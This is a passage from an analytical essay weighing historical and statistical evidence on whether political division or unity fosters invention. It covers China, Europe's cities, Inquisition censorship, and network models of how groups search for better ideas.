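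The greatest difficulty is estimating population. Weak governments lose track of their subjects, so their records undercount them, and dividing inventions by too small a population makes a period look more inventive than it was. Official figures show China's population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han collapse, while a modern estimate for the late third century is 23 million. If the period produced 100 inventions, the official figure would give 14 per million people and the modern estimate about 4. Huang uses historians' estimates rather than the raw registers, which should remove the worst of this error. But if those estimates still missed a quarter to a third of the people at the earlier peak, the gap in inventiveness between that peak and the Song would disappear.

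Even with perfect figures, inventions per head may be the wrong measure, because it reflects how inventive the average person was more than how fast the whole society's technology advanced. Total inventions are a better guide to that speed, since a society has to invent a pump only once, however many people use it. Assuming five people per household, the Song had nearly four times as many people in 1101 as China had in the late third century. With a score per head a third lower, they would still have produced about two and a half times as many inventions in the same number of years.

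The dates of the peak era also match China's periods of division less closely than Huang's summary suggests. SCCEI's *Lessons of History* (2023), a Stanford research centre's report on another of his lectures, places that era between the fourth century BC and the sixth century AD. The unified Qin and Han empires ruled for more than four of those ten centuries, and paper and the first seismograph date from the Han. Invention did not surge during the next period of division, from 907 to 960. In The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Huang suggests that this period was too short and that thought had already narrowed, though he concedes that the second point is a weaker defence. If the second explanation is right, having several states was not enough to produce invention without a variety of ideas.

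Apart from the reweighting, his answer to the Song objection is that lively commerce can advance technology under an autocracy, but not as far as an industrial revolution. He adds that the Song were moving towards a single ideology, Neo-Confucianism, which he considers one of the most restrictive in Chinese philosophy. Dong and Cheng find nearly the opposite. They searched the writings of Song Confucians for words expressing scepticism, broad learning and the search for underlying principles, and found that prefectures where these words were common also produced more scientific books. Academies that taught Neo-Confucianism helped to spread these attitudes. The measure is narrow, since half of the 339 books are works of geography. Prosperous prefectures may also have produced more of both kinds of writing, which would explain the correlation.

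The two accounts may be compatible. During most of the Song period, Neo-Confucianism was one school among several, and the official curriculum left out its commentaries. The Mongols later made it part of the examinations, and the Ming kept it there. The same ideas could have encouraged enquiry while scholars were free to reject them and discouraged it once their careers depended on accepting them.

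Huang says his evidence is a correlation, not a causal test. The examinations began at about the same time as lasting reunification, so we cannot separate their effects by studying one country. He was still presenting the work as a book in progress in Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025). According to the abstract in Harvard's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2024), the findings may overturn settled views "if valid". For now, the database is a good reason to doubt that the Song were China's undisputed peak, but weak evidence that division caused an earlier peak.

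### Lower taxes and larger collapses

Division may also protect progress without making anyone more inventive. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that unity made China richer in good times and more fragile in bad ones. They think China kept reuniting because of the danger from horse-riding nomads on the northern steppe. Europe's invaders, by contrast, came from several directions.

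Their model treats a continent as a line with a frontier at each end. Each ruler chooses where to put his capital and pays for an army whose strength fades with distance. He has to protect a certain share of the people or they will revolt. One empire can rule the whole line, or two states can divide it, in which case they also spend money fighting each other for territory. Let V be the tax revenue a government has left after paying for its army. If invaders come from one side only, then

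V(empire) > V(left state) + V(right state).

The proof is that the empire can copy whatever the state facing the invaders does, while taxing the whole continent and saving the cost of a second army. Two states have the advantage when strong invaders threaten both ends of the continent and armies weaken quickly enough with distance. A single army then has to be very large to defend both frontiers, and two smaller ones cost less.

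The Chinese record fits the first case. Each additional nomad attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher probability of unification in the long run, and China averaged 2.5 attacks per decade. Tax levels fit too. In 1750 the Chinese government collected 11.8 grams of silver per person, compared with an average of 58 in Europe and 109 in England. Taxes equalled about 6 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27 per cent in Europe. So for most subjects, the tax competition that Karayalcin's model predicts did not outweigh the cost of Europe's wars.

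Low taxes and internal peace let China's population grow faster, but when an empire fell, the disaster reached everywhere at once. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people each, against two in Europe. China lost roughly 30 million people between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol conquest, and may have lost another quarter of its population when the Mongols' own dynasty fell. After Rome, Europe's population collapsed across the continent only once, during the Black Death. The two regions' populations fluctuated to a similar degree until about 600, and the difference appeared only after China had settled into unity and Europe into division.

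These death tolls are rough, since governments tend to miscount in chaotic years. Some of China's rapid peacetime growth must also have been recovery, as survivors resettled empty land. But the contrast in stability appears in more than one set of population estimates, so it is better supported than most claims about invention in either region.

Ko and colleagues suggest that these collapses set back technology. Before modern records, much technical knowledge existed only in the memory and practice of skilled people. It grew slowly as the population grew and was lost quickly when many people died. China could therefore have been more inventive than Europe in a typical peaceful century and still have fallen behind over a thousand years. The researchers do not test this conjecture against a record of lost techniques.

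Imperial China faced invasion from the steppe and lost technical knowledge when its craftsmen died. A world kept in order by one AI system would have neither problem. But some of China's worst collapses began inside the state. An Lushan, whose rebellion in 755 nearly destroyed the Tang dynasty, was one of the dynasty's own generals. A single order removes the burden of rival armies, but it also removes any neighbour that would survive if the order failed.

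### Rome, Japan, Britain and the United States

Historians disagree about whether Rome was inventive. Moses Finley argued in 1965 that the ancient world added little to its stock of techniques, partly because its elite had slaves and looked down on manual work. Later scholars, including Kevin Greene and Andrew Wilson, responded with archaeological evidence, which includes far more watermills than Finley expected from the written sources. One complex at Barbegal in southern France had sixteen wheels. Roman builders also used concrete on a larger scale than anyone before them, and glassblowing spread across the empire within a few generations of its invention. But many of the basic devices were older than the empire, so Rome is better evidence that unity spreads techniques than that it produces them.

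Tokugawa Japan is closer to the arrangement in the river case, where an arbiter forbids war and leaves local customs alone. From 1603 to 1868 the shogun, a military ruler based in Edo, kept the peace among some 260 domains. Each domain had its own lord, who taxed, judged and often issued paper money. To raise income, many lords promoted local silk, paper, wax or sugar for sale in Osaka and Edo. The shogun made the lords live in Edo every other year, so they could easily see how the others ran their domains.

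Rivalry without war therefore produced some variation and copying. Farming and crafts improved, and literacy spread. But Japan's gun-making, once among the world's best, barely improved, as Hoffman's tournament model would predict. The central government could also suppress novelty throughout the country at once. It banned Christianity and most foreign travel, and in 1721 it issued an edict against new kinds of goods.

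American steam warships arrived in 1853 and showed how far Japan had fallen behind. Its domains responded to the foreign threat in different ways. Saga had begun casting iron cannon in a Western-style furnace even before the ships came, and Satsuma and Chōshū eventually overthrew the shogun and helped build a modern state. Local autonomy meant there were still people able to try something else, but the foreign threat gave them much of their reason to do it, and nobody knows how long the old order would have lasted without that threat.

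Britain, the first country to industrialise, had one parliament and one internal market. After the union of 1707, goods moved between England and Scotland without customs duties, while merchants on the Continent still paid tolls at many borders. Britain had powerful rivals abroad, so its example is consistent with the states-system theory, but it also shows how much institutional variety one state can contain. Scotland kept its own law, church and universities. According to the traditional account, the Glasgow guild of metalworkers refused to let James Watt open a workshop in the town because he had not served a full apprenticeship, but the university, which had its own jurisdiction in the same city, gave him a room. There he began the work that led to his steam engine.

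The United States is a harder case for the theory. By about 1900 it had become the world's leading industrial economy under one federal government, with no neighbour strong enough to threaten it. Its constitution stopped the states from taxing one another's goods but let them write most of their own laws on banks, companies and schools, and people could move freely between states. But Americans also borrowed heavily from foreign technology. Samuel Slater, who built the country's first successful water-powered cotton mill, had learned how the machinery worked as an apprentice in England and memorised the designs before he emigrated.

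### Divided regions that did not take off

Eighteenth-century India, Hoffman's example of constant war without rapid progress, did produce some original weapons. The southern kingdom of Mysore fired iron-cased rockets that British engineers later copied. The East India Company gained control of Bengal in the decade after 1757 and defeated Mysore in 1799. India's system of competing states had lasted less than a century, too short a time to show what division might have achieved over five centuries. Its history more strongly suggests that division can leave a region open to foreign conquest.

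Germany is more informative because its division lasted. The Holy Roman Empire may have contained as many as a thousand sovereign states, according to Ko and colleagues. This probably helped its thinkers, who could choose among many courts and universities. Gutenberg printed his Bible in Mainz, then the seat of a prince-archbishop. But merchants paid tolls at one border after another, and German industry grew rapidly only in the nineteenth century, after a customs union joined most of the states into one market in 1834. A degree of division that helps scholars may be too much for manufacturers.

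### What the inventive unified states had in common

The table sets out the main cases. The entries are rough judgements, made with hindsight, and historians would dispute several of them.

| | Strong outside rivals | Independent bodies or regions inside | Open internal market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song China | Yes | Some, such as academies and merchants | Largely | Many inventions in wide use, no industrial revolution |
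| Tokugawa Japan | Few before 1853 | Yes, the domains | Partly | Better farming and crafts, static weapons |
| Britain after 1707 | Yes | Yes | Yes | First to industrialise |
| United States in the 1800s | Few nearby | Yes | Yes | Leading industrial economy by about 1900 |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Very few | No | Strong in weapons and space, narrow elsewhere |
| India in the 1700s | Yes | Yes | Partly | Conquered before any take-off |

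Having outside rivals does not explain why some unified states innovated and others did not. The Soviet Union had as dangerous a rival as any state in history, yet Huang uses it as his example of a country whose inventions, such as advanced weapons, came almost entirely from the government, whereas American inventions also came from private firms and people's garages. The United States grew fastest when it had least to fear from its neighbours.

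Open markets and internal autonomy fit the record better, and they seem to work together. A large market makes an invention worth the effort, and autonomy means that an inventor needs only one of several people to agree to it. Huang's account of China's growth between 1978 and 2018 shows how both can exist under one party. Chinese provinces duplicated one another's industries and competed, whereas Soviet planners had given each republic its own speciality and so had no similar republic to compare it with. Chinese local officials also believed that Beijing would promote those whose economies grew. Studies disagree about whether Beijing did so, but Huang argues that the belief was enough to motivate them.

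Huang also thinks this internal competition was only part of the explanation. Chinese scientists trained at American universities, and Chinese start-ups used Hong Kong's courts and banks. He argues that China borrowed from abroad the academic freedom and legal independence that it did not allow at home, and he expects its innovation to slow as those ties weaken. The other inventive unified states could also learn from outsiders, the Americans from England and the Song from traders from across the Indian Ocean. A world government would be the first state with no outsiders to learn from, so it would have to maintain all of its variety within its own borders.

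Variety within a unified state also lasts only as long as the government allows it. In Norberg's account, as Econlib reports it, the Ming ended free movement within China and undid much of the Song's openness. Historians disagree about how much this damaged the economy, and many now see slower and more continuous growth across these centuries. But a merchant who lost the right to travel under the Ming had no other Chinese government to appeal to. In the United States, by contrast, a state that tried to tax its neighbours' goods would probably lose in court.

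## What statistics on European cities, borders and scholars show

Comparing a handful of large states leaves too many possible explanations for their differences. Europe's cities provide many more cases. Thousands of them passed from one state to another, or won or lost the right to govern themselves, while their rivers, soil and climate stayed the same. Researchers can therefore compare a city with its own past, and with similar cities whose government did not change.

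### Cities that changed hands

*Creative Destruction in the European State System* (Schönholzer and Weese, 2022) combines population figures for 2,182 cities with a digital atlas containing ten maps of Europe's borders for every year since 1000. The atlas assigns each place to the state that could actually tax it and make rules there, even if other rulers claimed it. Between 1000 and 1850, four in five cities changed hands at least once, and 45 per cent did so at least three times.

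The two economists could separate the harm done by the change itself from the effect of the new government because cities often returned to the state that had ruled them before. Prague left Habsburg control for less than two years during the Thirty Years' War, so a better or worse government cannot explain how it fared over the century. France took Nancy from the dukes of Lorraine in the same war and kept it for decades, which means Nancy's later growth reflects French rule as well as the upheaval.

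On average, cities shrank when they changed hands and then grew under a new state. Estimates of the size of both effects differ, and Schönholzer gives another pair of figures in *The entrepreneurial state* (2023), an essay for Works in Progress.

| Estimate | Cities covered | Loss from changing hands | Gain under a new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 draft, event studies | Those that changed at most twice | 29% | 24% |
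| 2022 draft, regressions | Any number of changes | 11% | 7.4% |
| 2023 essay | Not stated | Almost 30% | 20% |

The event studies follow each city from before its first change until at least two periods afterwards, where a period is a century up to 1700 and fifty years after that. They leave out the many cities that changed hands repeatedly. Those cities seem to have lost less each time, since adding just the ones with three changes lowers the estimated loss from 29 to 22 per cent. The loss the essay cites is evidently the event-study figure. The gain it cites is closest to another set of estimates in the draft, which range from about 18 to 22 per cent and mostly include cities with any number of changes.

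Each of these gains leaves out the loss caused by the change. By the estimates for all cities, a city that would otherwise have had 10,000 people loses 11 per cent from the change and gains 7.4 per cent from the new state, so it has about 9,600 people at the next count. Once the loss has faded, it has about 10,700, but that may take a long time. In another regression in the draft, cities were still about 10 per cent below their normal size a full period after a peacetime change. Changes during wars did more damage at first, but cities recovered from them faster.

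The gain probably didn't arise because conquerors picked cities that were about to boom. Cities that changed state had been growing no faster than others before the change. The gain was also about the same when ten or twenty cities changed hands together, usually because of a war or treaty that had little to do with any one of them.

Part of the gain came from better government. After a change, the average city belonged to a state whose cities did about 9 per cent better, though this estimate is only just statistically significant. About half of the improvement came from states in general getting better over time, and the other half from better states taking cities from worse ones. The better states also tended to have more active parliaments. This somewhat supports the idea that competition selected well-run states, an idea that the fate of Italy's rich city-states had made doubtful.

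However, nearly half of the immediate gain seems to have come from the change of government itself, whether or not the new one was better. Schönholzer and Weese suggest that a new state broke up patronage networks that had held the city back. The estimate is shaky, but if they are right, some of the benefit credited to rival states came from removing the people in charge, which an election can do without changing borders.

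The paper's broadest conclusion is that moderate competition is best. Cities that moved to another state once or twice between 1100 and 1850 did better, by almost 10 per cent per period at best, but from the third move onwards the harm began to outweigh the benefits. Government improved only slightly in northern Italy, which changed hands constantly, and little in most of France, where there was little competition. An earlier draft (2019) argued explicitly for an optimal level of competition, which the essay calls a "sweet spot".

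I would put less weight on that result than on the others.

 

The cities that changed hands most often lay on contested borders, and they may have grown slowly for that reason rather than because they changed hands. Changing hands twice in 750 years is also much less frequent than the one invasion a century that the essay treats as possibly useful. The measure counts how often rulers lost a city, not how many rivals they had, so it misses governments that improved because they feared losing a city, and so kept it.

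### Self-governing cities

A city could also get a new government by winning the right to run its own affairs, without joining another state. Many medieval cities became communes, with town councils that regulated trade, set taxes and restrained the local lord or bishop. *Creativity over time and space* (Serafinelli and Tabellini, 2022) examines whether self-government attracted or produced talent, using the places of birth and death of 21,906 well-known artists, writers, scholars and business people from the eleventh to the nineteenth century. Most of the records came from Freebase, a public database that drew heavily on Wikipedia.

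When a city became a commune, the number of famous people born there rose by about a quarter within the same century and rose further in the next. The absolute numbers are small, with a city of 20,000 people having roughly five famous births in a century instead of four. Communes also attracted more famous people from elsewhere. Wealth does not seem to explain the pattern, because except in a few fields such as business, neither a city's population nor its real wages predicted when its creative periods would come.

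Cities may have become communes for reasons that also encouraged talent, such as a revival of trade. Serafinelli and Tabellini therefore predicted each city's status from the share of other cities in its region that were communes, since self-government spread by example and where kings or emperors were weak. With this method, the estimated effect rose to almost 50 per cent. But the method assumes that the spread of self-government in a region affected creativity only through city councils. Weak emperors might also have censored less, whatever form of government a city had. Serafinelli and Tabellini control for creativity in neighbouring cities, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

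A commune did not have to be a sovereign state. English towns handled much of their own taxation and administration under a king strong enough to stop them from becoming independent. These results are therefore better evidence about local autonomy than about the number of states in Europe. Local autonomy can exist under one government, as it did in Britain and the United States.

The benefits of autonomy may not last, though. Stasavage (2014), in *Was Weber Right?*, found that politically autonomous cities at first grew faster in population than other cities, but later grew more slowly. Fuller, in *European City-States and Cardwell's Law*, reports from the working paper that the advantage lasted for about a century after independence. (Cardwell's law holds that no society stays technologically creative for very long.) Stasavage attributes this pattern to the merchants who ran these cities.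 They protected property and trade, which helped growth at first, but they also controlled the guilds and could use them to keep out newcomers and new methods.

Serafinelli and Tabellini could easily have missed such a decline in creativity, because their main analysis over time assumes that the effect of becoming a commune stays the same from a city's second century as a commune onwards. If Stasavage is right, a small independent polity can close itself to new ideas as thoroughly as an empire, although someone shut out by one city's guilds could try the next city.

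### Did borders help or hinder talented people?

Two papers from January 2026 address how easily people could in fact move elsewhere, and their findings seem at first to contradict each other. In *Divided into progress!*, Cabello (2026) finds that European cities produced more creative people when the region around them was more divided. Delabastita and colleagues find that borders kept such people from moving.

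Cabello's data run from 1100 to 1900. For each city and decade, they give the number of intellectuals and artists per inhabitant and a measure of how divided the surrounding region was, at distances from 100 to 500 kilometres. The measure is one minus the unity score that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used in their simulation, so a single state scores 0 and five equal states score 0.8. Cabello then tests whether division predicts creativity after allowing for the city's earlier creativity, its population, location, language and present-day country.

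Assigning people to cities takes some guesswork. The astronomer Johannes Kepler was connected with both Prague and Linz in 1611, so he adds one half to each city's count for that year. Such errors probably matter little across thousands of people.

Division across the wider region predicted creativity, but division close to the city did not. This fits the idea of exit, since a persecuted thinker needs a refuge within reach but gains nothing from living in a tiny state. Divided regions also had more universities, because rulers wanted to train their own officials and an established university could often block new ones only inside its own state. Pavia, for example, remained the only university in the duchy of Milan, but Milan's ruler could not stop a neighbouring prince from founding one.

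Some of these advantages survived political unification because the universities and religious minorities remained. Division may therefore have mattered partly because it created institutions that could later continue under a single government. Cabello's results do not establish how long those institutions stayed independent after unification.

Cabello also uses a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. By 1519, Charles V had inherited Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy through a series of marriages and early deaths. Nobody had planned this. It made Europe much less divided, and creativity then slowed.

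Luther had published his theses against the Church in 1517, so the new Habsburg empire and the Reformation began almost together, and Cabello attributes the slowdown to religious conflict. Although the inheritance was an accident, it therefore can't be used to separate the effect of unity from that of the religious conflict. Comparing regions helps more, because creativity declined less during these conflicts in cities with more divided surroundings, as one would expect if persecution was harder there.

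Delabastita and colleagues traced the movement of notable academics, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants between 1500 and 1800 by comparing their places of birth and death. Among pairs of regions with similar populations and the same distance between them, movement was about 172 per cent greater when both regions belonged to the same state than when they belonged to different ones.

The three economists do not treat the 172 per cent as the effect of the border itself, because regions in the same state also tend to share a language and have no mountains between them. For a better test, they compared pairs of regions that came under one ruler with similar pairs that stayed apart. Before the change, movement within the two groups had followed the same path. Afterwards, it rose by a statistically insignificant 4 per cent at first, by 43 per cent after 25 years, and by 91 per cent after a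 century. (The paper's introduction gives about 40 per cent for 50 years, so the pace is less certain than the direction.)

This movement mattered for growth. A region with 10 per cent more notable people had about 2 per cent more urban growth. The effect came from academics, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants, and not from nobles, politicians or soldiers.

The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. Cabello counts how many creative people lived in a place. Delabastita and colleagues measure how they moved between places, but don't estimate whether a united Europe would have had more of them overall. Borders can also affect different people differently. A painter looking for commissions may stay at home because of foreign guilds and unfamiliar laws, while a heretic crosses the border because the law is different there. Exit may need only a few people to move,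 but the economic gains from bringing talent together need many. Both papers rely on the same database of historical borders and partly on the same list of notable people, so a flaw in either source would affect both papers.

Political division may even have helped scholars by disrupting their lives. In *Political Fragmentation, Forced Mobility, and Knowledge Accumulation in Europe before 1800*, Becker, de la Croix and colleagues (2026) studied some 66,000 professors at 221 universities and other institutions of higher learning. Battles, plague and changes of ruler pushed some of them to move, and scholars who moved could learn from more colleagues. The researchers estimate that a nearby battle, by causing these extra moves, raised productivity by 40 per cent on an index of publications and later fame.

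That estimate may be too high, because scholars who lived longer had more time both to encounter a battle and to publish. But records by decade also show that scholars who moved after their first such shock published more in the following decades than those who stayed.

Becker and colleagues stress that scholars could move only because the universities were so alike. They taught similar courses in Latin, and a degree from one could allow its holder to teach at others. When Protestant troops captured Würzburg in 1631, the Jesuit mathematician Athanasius Kircher fled and was soon teaching in Avignon and later in Rome. Kircher found refuge within the Catholic Church, but a scholar in trouble with the Church itself had to move beyond its reach.

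### One Church across many states

Sixteenth-century Italy was divided into many states, including Venice, Genoa, Tuscany, Savoy and the Papal States, as well as the Spanish possessions of Milan and Naples. Its scholars' output still collapsed, which suggests that borders alone were not enough to protect ideas. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) counted the publications of scholars at universities and academies, including later editions of their work. The table gives the median number per published scholar.

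| | 1400–69 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| France | 20 | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany and Austria | 8 | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| Spain and Portugal | 32 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |

Italy fell behind at about the time the Church organised its censorship. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of forbidden books in 1559. In the sixteenth century, the authors whose work the Church banned were on average much better than the rest, judging by how much they published. The gap later shrank, either because the best authors had switched to safer subjects or the censors had changed their policy.

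Blasutto and de la Croix modelled how ideas pass between generations to estimate how much of the decline censorship caused. In their model, each new author draws on the previous generation's books and keeps the best idea. Books are either conformist or revolutionary, and printers choose which kind to produce. When the Church removes some revolutionary books, the next generation has fewer good revolutionary ideas to build on. This makes conformist work more attractive, so more people choose it, and the effect grows over time.

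In the model, the Church removed only 18 per cent of the revolutionary books in each generation, which was enough to cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52 per cent in the decades around 1500 to 29 per cent in 1680–1750.

Censorship lowered the average logarithm of publications per scholar by about 30 per cent. The loss in publications themselves was larger, because logarithms compress large numbers. For example, a scholar with 100 publications has a natural logarithm of about 4.6, and a figure 30 per cent lower corresponds to only about 25 publications. Half of the effect came from books being unavailable and half from talented people moving into compliant work. Italy's economic decline had about a quarter of the effect of censorship.

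These figures depend on the model, because there was no uncensored Italy to compare with. Some of Italy's decline may also reflect what later readers wanted, because the count includes later editions. The division into two halves is especially hard to check. But the general mechanism is plausible and worrying, since an authority that suppresses a fairly small share of work can change what many more people attempt.

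Other evidence on careers supports the same conclusion. In 1542 the Pope founded the Roman Inquisition, a system of courts that tried people for heresy. In *Science Under Inquisition*, Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2022) examined 11,669 notable Europeans born between 1454 and 1618. They estimate that without the Inquisition, the share of notable Italians who went into science would have stayed at about 16 per cent instead of falling to 12 per cent.

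The model separates three effects. Scientists became about 11 percentage points less likely to stay in or move to states where the Inquisition operated. Notable people who grew up in those states were about 4 points less likely to choose science. As a result, fewer scientists remained to teach the next generation. The sample contains only people who became famous, so it leaves out people whose careers the Inquisition ended before they could become famous.

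Borders gave Italians little protection from the Inquisition because the same authority operated on both sides. Dewitte and colleagues describe the Inquisition as a centrally organised policy that spread across the peninsula, where governments had close ties to the papacy. A border helps a fugitive only if the ruler on the other side can refuse to hand him over. Venice was the most independent of the Italian states, yet in 1593 it sent the philosopher Giordano Bruno to Rome, where he was burned at the stake in 1600. Local differences in enforcement still gave some shelter. Dewitte and colleagues cite research in which cities with milder enforcement attracted more notable people.

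The authority reached well beyond Italy. Cabello (2024) argues in *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth* that Catholic leaders could act together because they had a united Church, the power of imperial Spain and an effective system of inquisitions. They could also stop students from leaving. Spain banned Castilians from studying abroad in 1559 and extended the ban to Aragon in 1568.

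A border between two religious authorities did protect science in the Low Countries. The Dutch-speaking part revolted against Spain in 1566, and the course of the war eventually split it into a Protestant north and a Spanish south. Cabello finds that cities on the two sides had similar trends in the number of notable scientists until the split, after which the south fell far behind. Most of the borders in Italy, by contrast, separated governments that answered to the same authority on matters of belief.

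Protestant leaders also tried to impose their doctrines, and Cabello thinks they did less damage mainly because they could not coordinate. Places with several religions had more scientists, apparently more because diversity made repression harder than because different beliefs inspired new ideas. That is a narrower benefit than Mill expected from a "plurality of paths". Many historians of science doubt that the Counter-Reformation harmed science at all, and see the claim as left over from anti-Catholic propaganda. But propaganda does not easily explain the sudden gap between neighbouring Dutch-speaking cities.

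Researchers also disagree about the exiles. Dewitte and colleagues argue that the loss of teachers made Italy's decline worse with each generation. Cabello agrees that many scientists left Catholic territory but finds that their departure had a negligible effect on later science there. Europe as a whole did not lose the exiles' work, because they could continue it elsewhere. The physician Niccolò Buccella, for example, went to Poland when he came under threat for dissecting corpses in Padua. Publishers elsewhere could also publish banned books. According to VoxEU, Galileo's *Dialogo* came out again in Strasbourg in 1635.

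During the Reformation, political division could protect dissenters from the Church if some rulers were willing to defy it. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues in *How the Popes Helped Luther* that fragmentation left local rulers free enough to shelter reformers from central authorities and local rivals. In 1521 the Elector of Saxony hid Luther in a castle, shortly before the emperor declared him an outlaw.

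The Church in Italy is the closest case in these statistics to an arbiter whose rulings apply in every country. The resemblance is limited, since the Church set out to suppress ideas and the arbiter in the river case bans none. But the Italian evidence shows that a shared authority can narrow what people dare to think even when governments, armies and borders remain separate.

### What population and fame leave out

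Nearly all of these studies measure success by how many people lived in a city or how many of its people are famous today. Serafinelli and Tabellini found that changes in a city's population were almost unrelated to changes in its number of famous births, so evidence that a policy made cities larger is weak evidence that it made them more inventive.

Historians use city populations to estimate economic development because better records rarely exist. In a *Paper Summary* of an older study of European cities, AI Impacts calls urban population an imperfect proxy. One problem is that cities can grow through migration. If Nancy grew under French rule by attracting people from a neighbouring town, that town shrank, and Europe as a whole may have gained nothing. City figures also leave out the countryside, where most Europeans lived.

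Fame has different faults as a measure. Modern databases over-represent men, recent centuries and probably the English-speaking world, and they record group work poorly. The index that Becker and colleagues use ranks Martin Luther as the most productive university scholar in eight centuries. This is reasonable for a measure of influence, but few people would call him Europe's greatest researcher.

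Serafinelli and Tabellini's data also omit many lesser-known people who improved technology. They checked a list of 747 British mechanics and engineers from the industrial revolution and found fewer than a third of them in the data. The rest tended to come from the same cities as the famous people, which suggests that where famous people came from is a rough guide to where practical invention happened.

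Repression distorts the record further. A student who gave up astronomy for law out of fear may appear in these data as a successful lawyer, or not at all. Occasionally repression adds to the record instead. Domenico Scandella, a miller in north-eastern Italy, taught that the earth had formed like fermenting cheese and that people emerged from it like worms. The Inquisition sentenced him to death in 1599, and historians know his ideas because its officials wrote them down.

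All these comparisons also come from a continent of many states. A city in a large empire still had independent countries within reach, so the estimates cannot show how creative people would fare if there were no independent countries.

The largest gap in these data is moral progress. None of them record whether a city stopped torturing prisoners or began to tolerate a minority, and a city's growth can't substitute for that information. Liverpool's population, for example, grew more than tenfold during the eighteenth century, when it became Britain's leading slave-trading port.

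## Models and experiments on how groups search for better ideas

Europe's cities differed in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their borders. In a simulation or a laboratory, a researcher can give two groups the same problem and the same number of people, and change only who sees whose work. Researchers can use such studies to test whether the reasoning behind the argument is sound, and when people who work partly apart find something they would have missed together, though the results can't show what happened in Europe.

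### Five patrons or one

Separation can help even when nobody learns from anybody else. Suppose an inventor has a sound but strange project, and any given patron would accept it with probability 0.1. With one patron, the inventor's chance is 10 per cent. With five patrons who judge independently, the project fails only if all five refuse, so the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

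This is the position Columbus was in, since he needed only one court to agree.

The gain depends entirely on the patrons' independence. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that all five share one judgement, perhaps because they consult the same expert, and a 20 per cent chance that each decides alone. The inventor's chance is then

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.16.

Each patron is as open-minded as before, but most of the benefit of having five is gone. This is the simplest form of correlated error. Adding more patrons would barely help. Even a thousand patrons who shared a judgement four times in five would give the inventor only a 28 per cent chance, about the same as three independent patrons would. Scholars in sixteenth-century Italy were in roughly this position, because they could choose among many courts but the same Church advised every court.

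A single ruler can also give the project a 41 per cent chance of being backed if he commissions five independent reviews and commits himself to backing it when any one reviewer accepts it. But reviewers whom one ruler trains and promotes will tend to think alike, which pushes the chance back towards 10 per cent. The ruler must also keep his promise when four of the five reviewers tell him the project is foolish. Five kings need no such promise, because none of them can overrule the others. If the ruler instead followed the majority, as committees usually do, the project's chance would fall below 1 per cent.

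Backing every project that at least one reviewer likes also lets in more bad projects. Suppose each patron accepts unsound projects with probability 0.05, and inventors propose ten unsound projects for every sound one. Out of 110 proposals, a single patron would on average back one of the ten sound projects and five unsound ones. Five independent patrons would back about four sound projects and 23 unsound ones. That adds about three successes and almost 18 failures, so having five patrons is better overall only if a success does at least about six times as much good as a failure does harm. This is easy to believe for steam engines but less obvious for forms of government, where a failed trial can kill people.

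### How fast copying leaves a group stuck

In most real searches, people can also see and copy what others have achieved. Copying spreads good solutions, but people who copy usually stop developing their own. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between exploration (looking for new solutions) and exploitation (using the best one known so far).

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated the trade-off in 2007 with a hundred problem-solvers, each of whom had a solution made up of twenty yes-or-no choices. In every round, each problem-solver copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own. Otherwise, they tried changing one choice and kept the change if it helped. The value of each choice depended on several others, so a solution could be one that no single change would improve, even though a very different combination was far better. Researchers call this a local peak,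 because the search resembles climbing a hill in fog without knowing that there is a higher hill across the valley.

When everyone could see everyone else, the population soon copied the best early solution and then searched near it. When each person saw only a few neighbours, solutions spread slowly, so people further away had time to improve different ones. The fully connected population led at first, but the less connected one did better in the long run. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, reproduced this result with a newer model in which agents only copied one another.

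Lazer and Friedman's problem-solvers knew exactly how good each solution was. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in 2010 in which scientists have to estimate this from unreliable results. They choose between two methods, one of which succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts and the other in 49.9 per cent. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method currently looks better, and also sees the results of some colleagues. A scientist whose first estimate of a method's success rate is α/(α + β), and who then sees s successes in n attempts, revises the estimate to

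(α + s)/(α + β + n).

If α and β are small, the first results almost completely replace the scientist's initial opinion, whereas a scientist with values in the thousands changes the estimate only slowly.

A scientist in this model learns about a method only when somebody uses it. If the better method has an unlucky start, everyone in a fully connected community sees the bad results and switches, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist sees the results of only two neighbours, some scientists don't see the bad results and keep using the method. After 10,000 rounds, rings had settled on the better method more often than fully connected communities. In Hume's account, foreigners played a similar part in testing Descartes's philosophy.

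Stubbornness had the same effect as poor communication. When Zollman made the scientists stubborn by setting α and β very high, the fully connected community did best, because its members kept testing both methods until the evidence was overwhelming. But when the scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that groups benefit from transient diversity, meaning differences that last long enough for people to test the alternatives and then give way to agreement. By this standard, a world in which each polity kept its customs whatever its neighbours discovered would make very little progress, despite having plenty of variation.

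Other philosophers have since weakened the case for keeping scientists apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) varied the numbers in Zollman's model and found that limited communication helps only when the problem is very hard, for instance when a small community runs small experiments on two nearly equal methods.

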